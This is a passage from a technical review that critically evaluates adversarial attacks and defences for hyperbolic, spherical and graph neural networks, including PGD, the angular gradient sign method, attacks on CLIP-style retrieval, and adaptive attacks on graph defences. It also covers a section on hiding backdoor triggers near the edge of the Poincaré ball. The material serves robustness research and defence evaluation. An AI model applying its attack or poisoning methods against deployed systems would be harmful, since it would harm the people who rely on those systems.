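They then returned to the claim of van Spengler and colleagues that a Poincaré ResNet resists FGSM better than a Euclidean one. They trained 20- and 32-layer networks of both kinds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Clean accuracies were close: on CIFAR-10, for example, the 32-layer Poincaré network reached 87.5% and the Euclidean one 86.0%. Under ordinary FGSM, the two 20-layer networks did about equally well, but the 32-layer Poincaré network was clearly more robust than the Euclidean one.

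A Poincaré ResNet treats the three colour values of each pixel as a tangent vector and maps it into a three-dimensional ball. The Riemannian attack moves these points along hyperbolic paths and then converts them back into an ordinary image, using a step size that changes the image by an ℓ₂ distance of ε. It gave almost the same results as the ordinary attack, so the gap between the 32-layer networks remained. Van Spengler and colleagues conclude that the ordinary attack's geometry does not cause the gap. They think the two kinds of network learn different patterns, each with its own weaknesses.

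However, they also explain that the two attacks gave such similar results because the perturbations are so small that hyperbolic space is almost flat at that scale. They used a curvature of −0.1, and if colour values lie between 0 and 1, the conformal factor varies only from 2 for a black pixel to about 2.7 for a white one. The test is therefore less informative, since the Riemannian attack was nearly the same as the ordinary one and could hardly have closed the gap. It also changed only the steps taken at the input, so it could not correct any problem with gradients in later layers.

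Their positive evidence for different patterns comes from comparing errors under attack. For each true class, they calculated what share of the misclassified images went to each wrong class, then subtracted the Euclidean shares from the Poincaré ones. Several differences were far from zero. The Poincaré networks were more easily led to mistake a dog for a cat, and the Euclidean networks to mistake a truck for a ship. But two Euclidean networks trained from different random starting weights would also differ somewhat, and the comparison doesn't include such a pair as a baseline. The 2023 work also lacks this baseline. It found that averaging the scores of a Poincaré and a Euclidean network improved accuracy more efficiently than enlarging either one, but did not try averaging the scores of two Euclidean networks.

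### Two doubts about the remaining gap

Van Spengler's group show only the one-step attack because ten-step PGD gave almost the same results. This is surprising, because many-step attacks on undefended networks are normally much stronger. Jo and colleagues attacked the same type of 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 3.2/255 and found 59.10% accuracy under FGSM but 18.43% under 20-step PGD. The norm probably does not explain the difference, since they also found a large gap between one-step and many-step attacks under an ℓ₂ limit. One possible cause is the PGD update in the 2024 work, which as written multiplies the step size by the raw gradient. This gradient is tiny for an image that the network classifies very confidently, so ten steps might use little of the budget. Whatever the cause, the 32-layer Poincaré network's lead was measured against a weak attack.

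Batch normalisation is the other concern, because Poincaré ResNets use the statistics of the current test batch instead of running statistics. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, measured the effect of this choice in an ordinary 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.02 (about 5/255). They changed only the source of the statistics, without retraining the network.

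| Statistics used at test time | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running averages from training | 92.1% | 48.3% | 23.1% |
| Current test batch | 87.2% | 67.3% | 46.6% |

The 19-point gain under FGSM and the even larger gain under PGD exceed most of the leads attributed to hyperbolic geometry. Awais and colleagues suggest that an attack shifts the distribution of the network's features, which makes the stored averages inaccurate, while statistics from the attacked batch adjust to the shift. If so, the benefit depends on the attacker altering the whole batch, because a single adversarial image among clean ones would hardly change the batch's statistics.

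Unlike the 2023 study, the 2024 study does not mention switching off running statistics in its Euclidean networks. If those networks used running averages, normalisation alone could explain a gap at 32 layers, but it would then be odd that there was no gap at 20 layers.

### The angular gradient sign method

Jo's group take a different approach and aim at the network's features instead of its input space. Their angular gradient sign method works as follows:

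1. Run FGSM to get a provisional adversarial image.
2. Compute the flat feature vectors of the original image and the provisional one, h and h′, and take the shift Δh = h′ − h. If the network's embeddings are in the Lorentz model, first map them to the tangent space at the origin.
3. Split the shift into a radial part, which lies along h, and an angular part, which is perpendicular to it: v = Δh − ⟨Δh, u⟩u, where u = h/‖h‖.
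4. Backpropagate v to the pixels. This gives d, the gradient of ⟨h, v⟩ with v held fixed.
5. Discard the provisional image and take one full step from the original: x′ = x + ε · sign(d).

Suppose h = (4, 0) and FGSM moves it to (3.2, 0.6). The shift is (−0.8, 0.6), so most of it only shortens the vector. The angular part is (0, 0.6), and the new attack uses its whole budget to increase the second coordinate.

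Jo and colleagues motivate this with a test on a 32-layer Poincaré ResNet, trained on CIFAR-100 and attacked at 8/255. FGSM reduced accuracy from 53.44% to 19.67%, and the angular method reduced it to 13.93%. The radial part of FGSM's shift had no effect on its own. Jo and colleagues interpret the radial direction as depth in a hierarchy, from general to specific, and the angular direction as meaning within one level.

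They also built a multi-step version, which repeats the procedure, each time using the feature shift from the previous step. Their pseudocode does not define the first shift, which presumably comes from an FGSM step. The table gives the accuracy of the 32-layer networks.

| Dataset and budget | FGSM | Angular, one step | PGD, 20 steps | Angular, many steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 3.2/255 | 59.10% | 48.05% | 18.43% | 11.44% |
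| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.19% | 41.56% | 8.05% | 7.77% |
| CIFAR-100, 3.2/255 | 24.61% | 18.74% | 11.18% | 9.19% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 19.67% | 13.93% | 9.24% | 7.86% |

The most important result for a defender is that ordinary PGD, at the usual budget, reduces the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 8.05%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Breaking the network therefore requires no special attack, and the angular version of PGD lowers accuracy by only another 0.28 points. The one-step angular attack leaves accuracy at 41.56%, so it is far weaker than PGD, although it is stronger than FGSM. It also needs two gradient computations to FGSM's one, so two-step PGD would be a fairer baseline.

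The angular method helps more at smaller perturbation budgets. At 3.2/255 on CIFAR-10, the many-step version lowers accuracy by 7 points more than PGD does. A researcher who tested only with PGD at that budget would therefore overestimate the network's robustness.

Neither attack appears to reach the true worst case. On CIFAR-100, the many-step angular attack reduced the 20-layer network's accuracy to 9.28% with a budget of 3.2/255, but only to 9.43% with a budget of 8/255. The larger budget permits every perturbed image that the smaller one does, so a perfect attack would leave accuracy no higher with it. This may happen because the network is so confident on some images that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. FGSM would leave those images unchanged, so the feature shift would be zero and the angular method would have no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's scale-free loss could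 test this explanation, but Jo and co-authors do not use it.

### The missing Euclidean control

Jo's group attribute their method's success to hyperbolic geometry, but they attack only hyperbolic networks. Without a Euclidean control, their results do not support that explanation over a simpler one. Once the features are in a flat tangent space, the method uses only ordinary dot products, and none of its five steps uses the curvature, so anyone could run it unchanged on a Euclidean network.

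Radial shifts can also be harmless in Euclidean networks. In a linear output layer without bias terms, lengthening or shortening the feature vector multiplies every class score by the same factor, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. With small bias terms, few labels would change. A Euclidean network might well give the same result, with the radial shift having almost no effect and the angular shift causing nearly all the errors.

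A very similar attack already existed for Euclidean networks. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) take an existing adversarial image, measure how it shifts the features at a chosen layer, and search for a new image that shifts them further in the same direction. The angular method does nearly the same at the final features, but first removes the radial part.

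Huang and colleagues mainly wanted adversarial images that would fool other networks, but their method often worked better on the attacked network too. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.015 (about 3.8/255), 20 steps of repeated FGSM left one 18-layer network with 3.3% accuracy, while ten such steps followed by ten of the feature-based attack left 1.8%. For another network, the corresponding accuracies were 2.6% and 0.8%. These results use the best layer for each network, usually a late one. An earlier layer was better for fooling other networks, but it left the 18-layer network with 7.6% accuracy, making the feature-based attack weaker than repeated FGSM. Huang and colleagues suggest that a feature-based loss is simpler and therefore easier to optimise, an explanation that does not involve curvature.

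Two further tests would separate the possible causes. The first is to run the angular method on a Euclidean ResNet with the same depth and normalisation. The second is to attack the Poincaré ResNet using the whole feature shift, which would show whether removing the radial part makes the attack more effective.

### Image and caption retrieval

Jo and co-authors also attacked HyCoCLIP, which places images and captions together in the Lorentz model so that a search can find the right caption for an image, or the reverse. The score is recall at 5, the share of searches with a correct match among the top five results. The table gives results for the larger of two versions of HyCoCLIP on two standard collections of captioned photographs, at an attack budget of 3.2/255.

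| Search | No attack | FGSM | Angular, one step | PGD | Angular, many steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO, caption to image | 58.4% | 15.9% | 12.6% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| COCO, image to caption | 72.0% | 20.1% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Flickr30K, caption to image | 84.9% | 27.2% | 24.9% | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| Flickr30K, image to caption | 92.6% | 29.5% | 26.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |

The pattern is the same as for classification. The angular method improves on FGSM by 2 to 5 points, but ordinary PGD does far more damage than either. The angular step moves embeddings further, as intended. On COCO, the average hyperbolic distance between the original and attacked embeddings was 0.31 under FGSM and 0.36 under the angular method. HyCoCLIP's collapse is unsurprising because it received no adversarial training, but the result shows that hyperbolic embeddings alone do not protect a retrieval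 model, even at 40% of the usual budget.

### Training on angular examples

Training on examples from the angular attack might remove any particular weakness the attack exposes. Jo and colleagues trained 20-layer Poincaré ResNets on clean images alone, on clean images plus FGSM examples, and on clean images plus angular examples.

| Dataset and attack | Clean training | FGSM examples | Angular examples |
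| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, none | 84.76% | 81.65% | 82.31% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 8.67% | 56.58% | 55.08% |
| CIFAR-10, angular | 8.30% | 52.46% | 51.07% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 49.63% | 47.81% | 46.96% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 9.61% | 26.45% | 27.99% |
| CIFAR-100, angular | 7.91% | 23.61% | 25.66% |

On CIFAR-10, training on FGSM examples protected better than training on angular examples, even against the angular attack. On CIFAR-100, training on angular examples was better by about 2 points against both attacks but reduced clean accuracy slightly more. Training on angular examples therefore has no consistent advantage.

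The first column is inconsistent with the rest of the work. It lists the clean-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8.67% accuracy under FGSM, but the main experiments report 49.63% for the same network under FGSM at 8/255, and the paper does not explain the difference. The table's CIFAR-10 figures of 8.67% and 8.30% are much closer to the main results for the many-step attacks, which are 8.86% under PGD and 8.35% under the many-step angular attack. On CIFAR-100, the column's 9.61% is also close to the 9.43% for PGD and far from the 17.78% for FGSM.

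The first column of the table probably comes from many-step attacks and the other two from one-step attacks. The proper baseline for FGSM on CIFAR-10 would then be 49.63%, and training on FGSM examples would have added 7 points instead of 48. This reading also fits the conclusion of Jo's group that training on angular examples brings only modest gains. The whole table could instead use many-step attacks under the wrong names, but then a small network trained on one-step examples would have 56.58% accuracy under PGD, which is hard to believe because the RobustBench models average 53.4% under AutoAttack. Either way, the table does not establish how well the trained networks withstand PGD at the usual budget.

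### Backdoor triggers near the edge of the ball

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also mount a backdoor attack, adding a pattern called a trigger to some training examples and giving them a label of the attacker's choice. The trained model behaves normally on clean inputs but assigns that label whenever the trigger is present. In *Geometry-Aware Backdoor Attacks*, Baheri (2025) argues that hyperbolic space makes triggers easier to hide.

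The argument uses the fact that coordinates in the Poincaré ball understate distances near the edge. For c = 1, suppose a trigger moves a point at radius r outwards by a hyperbolic distance s. Its coordinates change by

κ = (1 − r²) · tanh(s/2) / (1 + r · tanh(s/2)).

A trigger of size s = 1 changes the coordinates by 0.46 at the centre, 0.062 at radius 0.9 and 0.006 at radius 0.99. If a detector's score changes by at most L per unit of coordinate distance, the trigger can change the score by at most Lκ, where κ is the change in coordinates. Near the edge, the trigger therefore barely changes the detector's score, although it still moves the classifier's input by one unit of hyperbolic distance.

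Baheri notes that the guarantee of stealth does not hold for detectors that use hyperbolic distance, since the trigger has size s everywhere under that measure. In a hybrid network, a detector could also read the flat feature vector before the exponential map. An outward step of s lengthens that vector by s/2 at any radius, so the trigger is no harder to detect there when the point is near the edge. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can move points in the ball directly. An attacker who adds a pattern to an image needs that pattern to produce the desired shift after passing through the network's ordinary layers.

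Baheri's second theorem concerns defences that pull every point inwards by an amount that depends only on its distance from the centre. Such a defence moves a point that a trigger has pushed outwards and a clean point at the same distance by the same amount, so it must also move clean points. Suppose that, with probability β, it pulls a triggered input back by at least a fraction a of the trigger's size s, and that the pull grows by at most k for each unit of distance. Then, with probability at least β, it moves a clean input by at least (a − k)s. With s = 1, a = 0.8, k = 0.2 and β = 0.9, at least 90% of clean inputs move by 0.6 or more. If the model's outputs are sensitive to radial movement, they change in proportion to it.

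The loss of accuracy may be small in practice. The theorem bounds only the change in outputs, and a radial shift left accuracy unchanged in the experiment by Jo and colleagues. The bound also doesn't constrain some defences. For feature clipping, for example, k = 1 and the guaranteed movement is zero or less. A clipped network can therefore undo part of an outward trigger without moving clean points that lie inside the clipping limit.

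The experiment is a poor test of the theory. Baheri took newsgroup posts on five topics, reduced each to 50 numbers, and assigned half the posts to radii between 0.2 and 0.5 and the rest to radii between 0.5 and 0.85. The classifier was a feedforward network with an outlier detector, and the description mentions no hyperbolic layers. With 5% of the training data poisoned, a trigger that varied with radius succeeded in 97.0% of cases and a uniform trigger in 62.7%. The detector caught 15.2% of the varying triggers and 45.8% of the uniform ones.

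Several details weaken the link to geometry. Without the scaling by radius, the new trigger still succeeded in 84.5% of cases, so more than half of its advantage came from other features, such as the choice of which examples to poison. The success rate was 93% in the inner region, 91% in the middle and 97% in the outer region, so it did not rise steadily towards the edge. These figures are also hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 97.0%, which would require every test point to be in the outer region. The text describes a trigger that grows towards the edge, but the formula in the algorithm makes it shrink. A convincing test would use a trained hyperbolic network, embeddings at the radii that training produces, and a detector that measures hyperbolic distance.

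## Curved embeddings combined with adversarial training or graph defences

Hyperbolic layers alone leave a network almost defenceless against PGD at the usual perturbation budget, but they might still improve a defence that already works. Earlier evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that their clipped hybrids lost their lead once they trained both networks adversarially, while Yue and colleagues gained 3.4 points by adding hyperbolic distance to adversarial contrastive learning. There are now larger experiments on CLIP, features on a sphere and networks that classify graph nodes.

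### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP with a label tree

CLIP can classify images from datasets it never trained on, because it only needs the names of the classes. Adversarial fine-tuning continues CLIP's training on attacked ImageNet images, in the hope that the robustness carries over to other datasets. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by matching each attacked image to the text of its correct label. Dong and colleagues add a tree of labels in the Poincaré ball:

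1. For each ImageNet class, look up its broader categories in WordNet, a database of word meanings. A wolf is a canine, a mammal and an animal. The tree has up to five levels above the classes, and each label on it becomes a short text prompt.
2. Run the images and prompts through CLIP's two encoders, and carry the resulting vectors into the ball with the exponential map.
3. Average the embeddings of all wolves in the batch to represent "wolf", then average wolves and dogs to represent "canine", and so on up the tree. The average is a hyperbolic one, which lies closer to the centre than a flat one. For two points at radius 0.9 in perpendicular directions, it lies at radius 0.41, compared with 0.64 for the flat average.
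4. At each level, give every label a probability proportional to exp(−d), where d is its hyperbolic distance from the averaged image embedding. The comparison also includes unrelated labels from the levels directly above and below.
5. Take three PGD steps to find perturbations that raise the loss at all levels at once. The weight of a level falls from 1 for the classes themselves to 1/6 at the top. The attack also shifts the text embeddings slightly.
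6. Update the image encoder and the last layer of the text encoder on the attacked data.

Further penalties preserve the tree's hierarchy by pushing each broad label at least 0.01 closer to the centre than the labels beneath it, and each image at least 0.01 further from it than the image's own label. They also keep each image at a hyperbolic distance of about 0.05 from its label.

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 and tested on ImageNet and 14 other datasets. The strongest competing method was AoS, a 2025 method from a group that included some of the same researchers. The table gives average accuracy over the 15 datasets.

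| Model | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 64.90% | 2.69% | 7.21% | – | – |
| TeCoA | 52.62% | 37.62% | 38.91% | 25.43% | 8.38% |
| AoS | 61.70% | 42.18% | 43.88% | 26.70% | 9.51% |
| Hyperbolic tree | 62.14% | 42.72% | 44.34% | 27.19% | 9.92% |

Nearly all of the robustness comes from adversarial fine-tuning, which TeCoA already provides. The hyperbolic tree adds 5 points to TeCoA under AutoAttack and about half a point to AoS. It also recovers most of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses. Training takes about 73 minutes per epoch, versus 131 for AoS, which uses many more altered copies of each image and text.

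The half-point lead over AoS is probably real. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other image encoders and with three larger training budgets, and the hyperbolic tree led under AutoAttack every time, by 0.4 to 0.8 points. On chest X-rays, however, AoS resisted PGD better on two of three datasets.

All of these models are fragile at larger perturbation budgets. At 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the hyperbolic tree's accuracy falls below 10%. Fine-tuning at 4/255 raises it to 14.71% under AutoAttack but lowers clean accuracy to 38.75%.

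### Hierarchy and curvature

A label tree can also be used in flat space. Dong and colleagues trained flat versions that classify at every level of the same tree. The best of these used the same penalties and a separately tuned softmax temperature for each level. The temperature controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in score. The last two columns give accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, first for the classes themselves and then for the broader categories.

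| Model | Clean | Classes, attacked | Categories, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA | 52.62% | 37.62% | 47.20% |
| Flat tree | 53.24% | 38.16% | 55.38% |
| Flat tree, penalties and tuned temperatures | 57.67% | 39.90% | 56.04% |
| Hyperbolic tree | 62.14% | 42.72% | 57.13% |

The tree accounts for most of the gain on broad categories, where the best flat version achieves 8.8 of the 9.9 points. On the classes themselves, that version achieves only 2.3 of the 5.1 points. The other 2.8 came with the switch to hyperbolic space, which makes this some of the better evidence that a hyperbolic loss can help adversarial training.

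Up to 1.25 of those 2.8 points could come from the extra labels from neighbouring levels, if the flat versions lacked them. The hyperbolic model drops to 41.47% without these labels, and Dong and colleagues do not say whether the flat versions had them. The hyperbolic average itself contributes little, since averaging the images of each class in flat space and then mapping the result into the ball lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.47 points.

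The loss also depends on angles differently. If all embeddings lie at the same radius near the edge of the ball, exp(−d) is almost exactly proportional to 1/(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between image and label. For unit vectors, this is equivalent to weighting each label by the inverse square of its Euclidean distance from the image. A flat classifier could use this rule directly, without the exponential map, but none of the flat versions appears to have done so. As with Yue and colleagues' contrastive loss, the benefit may come from the penalty on angles rather than from hyperbolic space.

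It is unclear how close to the edge the embeddings lie. The margin theorem that motivates the method gives the largest margins near the edge, but two of the penalties conflict there. Moving outwards from radius 0.98 to 0.99 covers a hyperbolic distance of 0.70, while the penalties favour a radial step of at least 0.01 and a hyperbolic distance of only 0.05. An embedding can satisfy both only within a radius of about 0.78, where even a perfectly aligned image has a margin of roughly 3.5.

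However, the lead over AoS disappeared in a test with a looser numerical safeguard. The software caps the radius at 1 − ξ, with ξ = 10⁻⁵, which is equivalent to clipping feature vectors at length 6.1. With ξ = 10⁻⁶, equivalent to clipping at 7.25, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.72% to 42.05% and clean accuracy from 62.14% to 61.24%, both slightly below AoS. If embeddings reach the cap, the lead depends on a setting meant only to prevent rounding errors. If they never reach it, ξ has no effect, and the 0.67-point drop under AutoAttack is ordinary variation between training runs.

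Misplacing classes in the tree reduced robust accuracy only slightly. When Dong and colleagues assigned 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the wrong categories, accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack fell from 44.59% to 43.10%. TeCoA scored 39.07%, so the method kept nearly three quarters of its advantage over TeCoA.

### Classification at test time

Dong and colleagues test their model with the protocol of earlier fine-tuning methods, which ranks labels by the cosine similarity between the image and text vectors. They do not mention using hyperbolic distance in testing. If they followed the protocol exactly, the finished model is an ordinary CLIP network with new weights, and the Poincaré ball was used only in training.

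As in Yue and colleagues' design, the classifier under attack then has no exponential map that could mask gradients, so its robustness figures are easier to trust. For the same reason, the hyperbolic margin theorem does not apply to it.

### Features on a sphere

A sphere has positive curvature, and placing features on one takes a single line of code. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, scale both the feature vector z and the weight vector of each class to length 1. The score of class k is then cos θ_k, the cosine of the angle between the two. During training, they subtract a margin m from the correct class's cosine and multiply all the scores by a constant s, so the loss for an image of class y is

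−log( exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / [exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{k≠y} exp(s cos θ_k)] ).

The CIFAR-10 experiments use s = 15 and m = 0.2. The margin m forces the network to separate the correct class from the others by more than is needed to classify the image correctly.

Their main argument is that an ordinary attack wastes part of its budget changing the length of z, which does not affect the label if the output layer has no bias terms. They tested this on a normally trained Euclidean network, whose accuracy was 50.37% under two-step PGD and 33.75% under the same attack with the length removed from its loss. Jo and colleagues later reported a similar advantage for attacks that ignore the length of the features and attributed it to hyperbolic geometry, but the earlier experiment shows that the effect also occurs in a Euclidean network.

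Adversarial training with these stronger examples seemed to help a lot. The table compares ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with and without hypersphere embedding, at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

| Attack | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.97% | 59.36% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 51.63% | 57.59% |
| FAB | 51.23% | 54.45% |
| Attack on internal features | 52.38% | 52.88% |
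| SPSA, 80 steps | 65.67% | 65.97% |

The gain is about 6 points under PGD but less than 1 under the feature attack and the gradient-free SPSA. Pang and colleagues then ran PGD on their own training loss, with s and m included. After 500 steps, accuracy fell to 52.54%, only 0.9 points above ordinary adversarial training.

The scale of the scores probably explains most of the difference. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so without the factor s, softmax gives the likeliest class at most e², or 7.4, times the probability of the least likely one. An attack on this loss pushes towards all nine wrong classes at once, although it only needs to reach the nearest one. The ablations fit this explanation. Under 20-step PGD, scaling only the features gave 54.46% and scaling only the class weights gave 53.93%, both close to the baseline. Scaling both, which is needed to confine the scores to this range,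 gave 58.95%.

Under AutoAttack, which includes a scale-free loss, a larger network with hypersphere embedding reached 53.74% accuracy. RobustBench lists two networks with the same architecture that use ordinary adversarial training, at 53.42% and 54.39%. The second comes from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, which tuned routine training settings and warned that researchers can mistake the effects of these settings for those of a new method. Hypersphere embedding therefore has no clear advantage over well-tuned adversarial training.

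Larger networks and more training data have achieved far more. The top leaderboard entry reaches 73.71% with a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. It ranks above the MeanSparse entry, which an adapted attack reduces to 73.10%.

### Fixed class centres

The previous year, an overlapping group had proposed a geometric defence that was supposed to work without adversarial training. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, choose a centre μ_k for each class before training starts and never move it. All centres have length 10 and point as far away from each other as possible. With ten classes, any two are about 96 degrees and 14.9 units apart. The Max-Mahalanobis center loss simply pulls the features of each image towards the centre of its class:

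½‖z − μ_y‖².

The network assigns an image to the nearest centre. If an image's features are exactly at the right centre, an attacker has to move them at least 7.5 units to change the label. Pang and colleagues argued that the dense clusters around the centres would also give the network enough nearby examples to learn a robust rule.

On CIFAR-10, they reported 92.7% clean accuracy and 24.8% under 50-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 3.6% under the same attack with the usual loss. They called the attack adaptive because it used the new loss instead of cross-entropy. Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered accuracy only to 17.5%, which was already a warning sign. A network that loses nearly three quarters of its accuracy at 8/255 should lose most of the rest at 16/255.

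Tramèr and colleagues found that the score was typically near 0 for the correct class and near −200 for the others, a gap that roughly matches the squared distance of 222 between centres. Cross-entropy works badly as an attack loss when the gaps are this large. Dividing the scores by a constant before attacking cut accuracy from 24% to 18%. They then stopped using the scores and instead moved the image's features directly towards each wrong centre in turn, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

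Pang and colleagues had used almost the same loss in their targeted attack, which left accuracy at 26.6%. The successful attack differed mainly by trying every wrong class and optimising the loss more thoroughly, so the right loss alone was not enough to make the original evaluation reliable. The centres were far apart, but nothing prevented a tiny change to an image from moving its embedding that far.

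The fixed centres kept some robustness when combined with adversarial training. The original work reported 53.5% to 55.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD for two such networks. RobustBench lists the defence at 43.48% under AutoAttack, using the same small architecture. There is no matching network trained with the usual loss, so it is unclear whether the centres contributed to the robustness.

### Hyperbolic networks for graphs

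A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers linked by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. An attacker usually adds or deletes edges, either before training (poisoning) or after it (evasion). The number of changes allowed, called the budget, is set as a share of the existing edges.

Hyperbolic versions of these networks suit graphs that resemble trees, and Gromov's δ measures how close the resemblance is. Any four nodes can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of two shortest-path lengths, one for each pair. Gromov's δ is the smallest number for which the two largest sums never differ by more than 2δ. In a tree the two largest sums are always equal, so δ = 0, while a square of four nodes has sums of 4, 2 and 2, so δ = 1. Adding a few edges can therefore destroy the tree-like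 structure that a hyperbolic network relies on.

Malik, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *HyperDefender*, found that three hyperbolic networks lost accuracy steadily under poisoning, just as an ordinary graph network did. Their remedy has two stages. The first learns a hyperbolic embedding for every node and converts it into flat features, using random functions built around points on the edge of the ball. The second feeds these features into an existing flat defence. They tried four:

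- Pro-GNN, which learns a cleaned graph that stays close to the attacked one, has few edges and links nodes with similar features
- RWL-GNN, which also learns a cleaned graph
- GNNGuard, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes
- Jaccard, which deletes such edges before training

The experiments used an airport network, a simulated disease outbreak and Cora, a citation network. The next table shows how each defence's accuracy changed when a targeted attack called RND perturbed 10% of the graph. "Flat" means the defence used its usual features, and "hyp." means it used hyperbolic ones.

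| Defence | Airport, flat | Airport, hyp. | Disease, flat | Disease, hyp. | Cora, flat | Cora, hyp. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro-GNN | 83.1 → 68.9 | 94.9 → 93.3 | 68.5 → 59.8 | 80.3 → 62.6 | 81.3 → 61.6 | 84.2 → 61.6 |
| GNNGuard | 81.8 → 68.5 | 96.1 → 86.0 | 69.4 → 48.4 | 78.7 → 53.2 | 76.6 → 56.6 | 82.0 → 45.4 |
| RWL-GNN | 70.3 → 63.5 | 94.5 → 83.1 | 67.7 → 54.9 | 78.7 → 56.3 | 78.2 → 57.2 | 79.3 → 68.0 |
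| Jaccard | 76.7 → 68.7 | 95.0 → 82.4 | 79.5 → 51.6 | 80.3 → 54.7 | 80.6 → 43.8 | 80.6 → 64.0 |

After the attack, the hyperbolic version is more accurate in ten of the twelve pairs. Much of this advantage existed before the attack, especially on the airport network, where hyperbolic features add between 12 and 24 points on the clean graph. In seven of the twelve pairs, the hyperbolic version loses more accuracy to the attack than the flat one. Hyperbolic features improve classification on tree-like graphs but do not consistently make the classifier more resistant to attack.

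Malik and colleagues also conclude that their framework partly restores the hierarchy that an attack destroys. On the disease network, which started as a perfect tree, one attack raised δ to an average of 3.08, and the Pro-GNN version of the framework lowered it to 0.83. On Cora, however, δ started at 3, fell to 2.67 after the same attack, and fell further to 1.50 after the defence. The defence therefore made Cora more tree-like than it was before the attack instead of restoring its original hierarchy.

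### Adaptive attacks on graph defences

Malik and colleagues test HyperDefender only against attacks that perturb the graph before the defended network trains on it and that use no knowledge of the defence. They report no adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against HyperDefender itself, which matters because most of the flat defences they build on had already done badly in adaptive tests.

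Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 graph defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. Before running any experiments, they picked seven defences, including Pro-GNN, GNNGuard and Jaccard, and they designed attacks for each. They measured robustness by adding up accuracy over a range of attack budgets. By this measure, robustness was 40% lower on average under the adaptive attacks than under attacks copied from an undefended network. Almost half of the defences were less robust than the undefended network, and most of the others were about as robust.

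Some of the attacks were simple. A defence that filters out edges between dissimilar nodes does not stop an attacker who adds only edges that pass the filter. A first working attack on Jaccard, a defence of this kind, took about half an hour to develop. GNNGuard was unusually sensitive to deleted edges, which filtering cannot restore.

Attacking Pro-GNN took more work because it relearns the graph during training. Perturbations that fooled one trained copy often failed on copies trained with a different random seed, so Mujkanovic and colleagues optimised the attack against several copies at once. For a stronger poisoning attack, they differentiated through the training process, left out one term of the loss that has no usable gradient, and started from a perturbation that already worked on an undefended network. They always ran the final test on the complete defence.

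HyperDefender uses the filters and graph-cleaning steps that the adaptive attacks got around, and its gains were measured with the kind of evaluation that overstated those defences. The attack results do not prove that HyperDefender fails, because its hyperbolic features change the input to each defence. RWL-GNN was also not among the seven defences attacked.

An easy first check would be to run HyperDefender on the perturbed graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues released as a minimum test for new defences. The graphs made to attack Pro-GNN were particularly effective against other methods. One of the two datasets is Cora ML, a citation network like the one Malik and colleagues used. If HyperDefender remained robust on those graphs, the next step would be to differentiate through its whole training process, including the hyperbolic node embeddings, and use the gradients to optimise the edges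 against it.

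## Adaptive attacks on defences that project inputs onto a learned manifold

Like graph defences, earlier image defences did badly once attackers took them into account. In 2017 and 2018, four research groups proposed cleaning each image before classification by moving it towards a learned version of the data manifold. All four defences can protect an existing classifier without changing it. Other researchers attacked each defence within about a year, exploiting both the classifier's errors on the manifold and the projection's errors.

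### MagNet and APE-GAN

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) approximates the manifold with autoencoders trained only on clean images. Such an autoencoder, ae, should reconstruct natural images well and other images badly. A detector rejects an image x if the reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖ is above a threshold. On MNIST, the threshold is set so that each detector rejects at most 0.1% of clean validation images. A "reformer" then replaces each remaining image with ae(x), and the classifier labels the result. On CIFAR-10, two more detectors reject an image if the classifier's outputs for x and ae(x) differ too much.

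The tiny CIFAR-10 autoencoder has hidden layers that hold three numbers per pixel, as many as the image itself, so its structure doesn't force images onto a surface with fewer dimensions. Only its training to remove faint random noise pushes it toward mapping images onto such a surface.

Meng and Chen first tested attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. The defended classifier's accuracy on MNIST was above 99% under nine of ten attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it ranged from 76.3% to 100%. Under one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0% without the defence and 93.7% with it. The figures for the defended classifier count rejected adversarial images as successes, so some of the CIFAR-10 figures can exceed the 86.8% accuracy on clean images.

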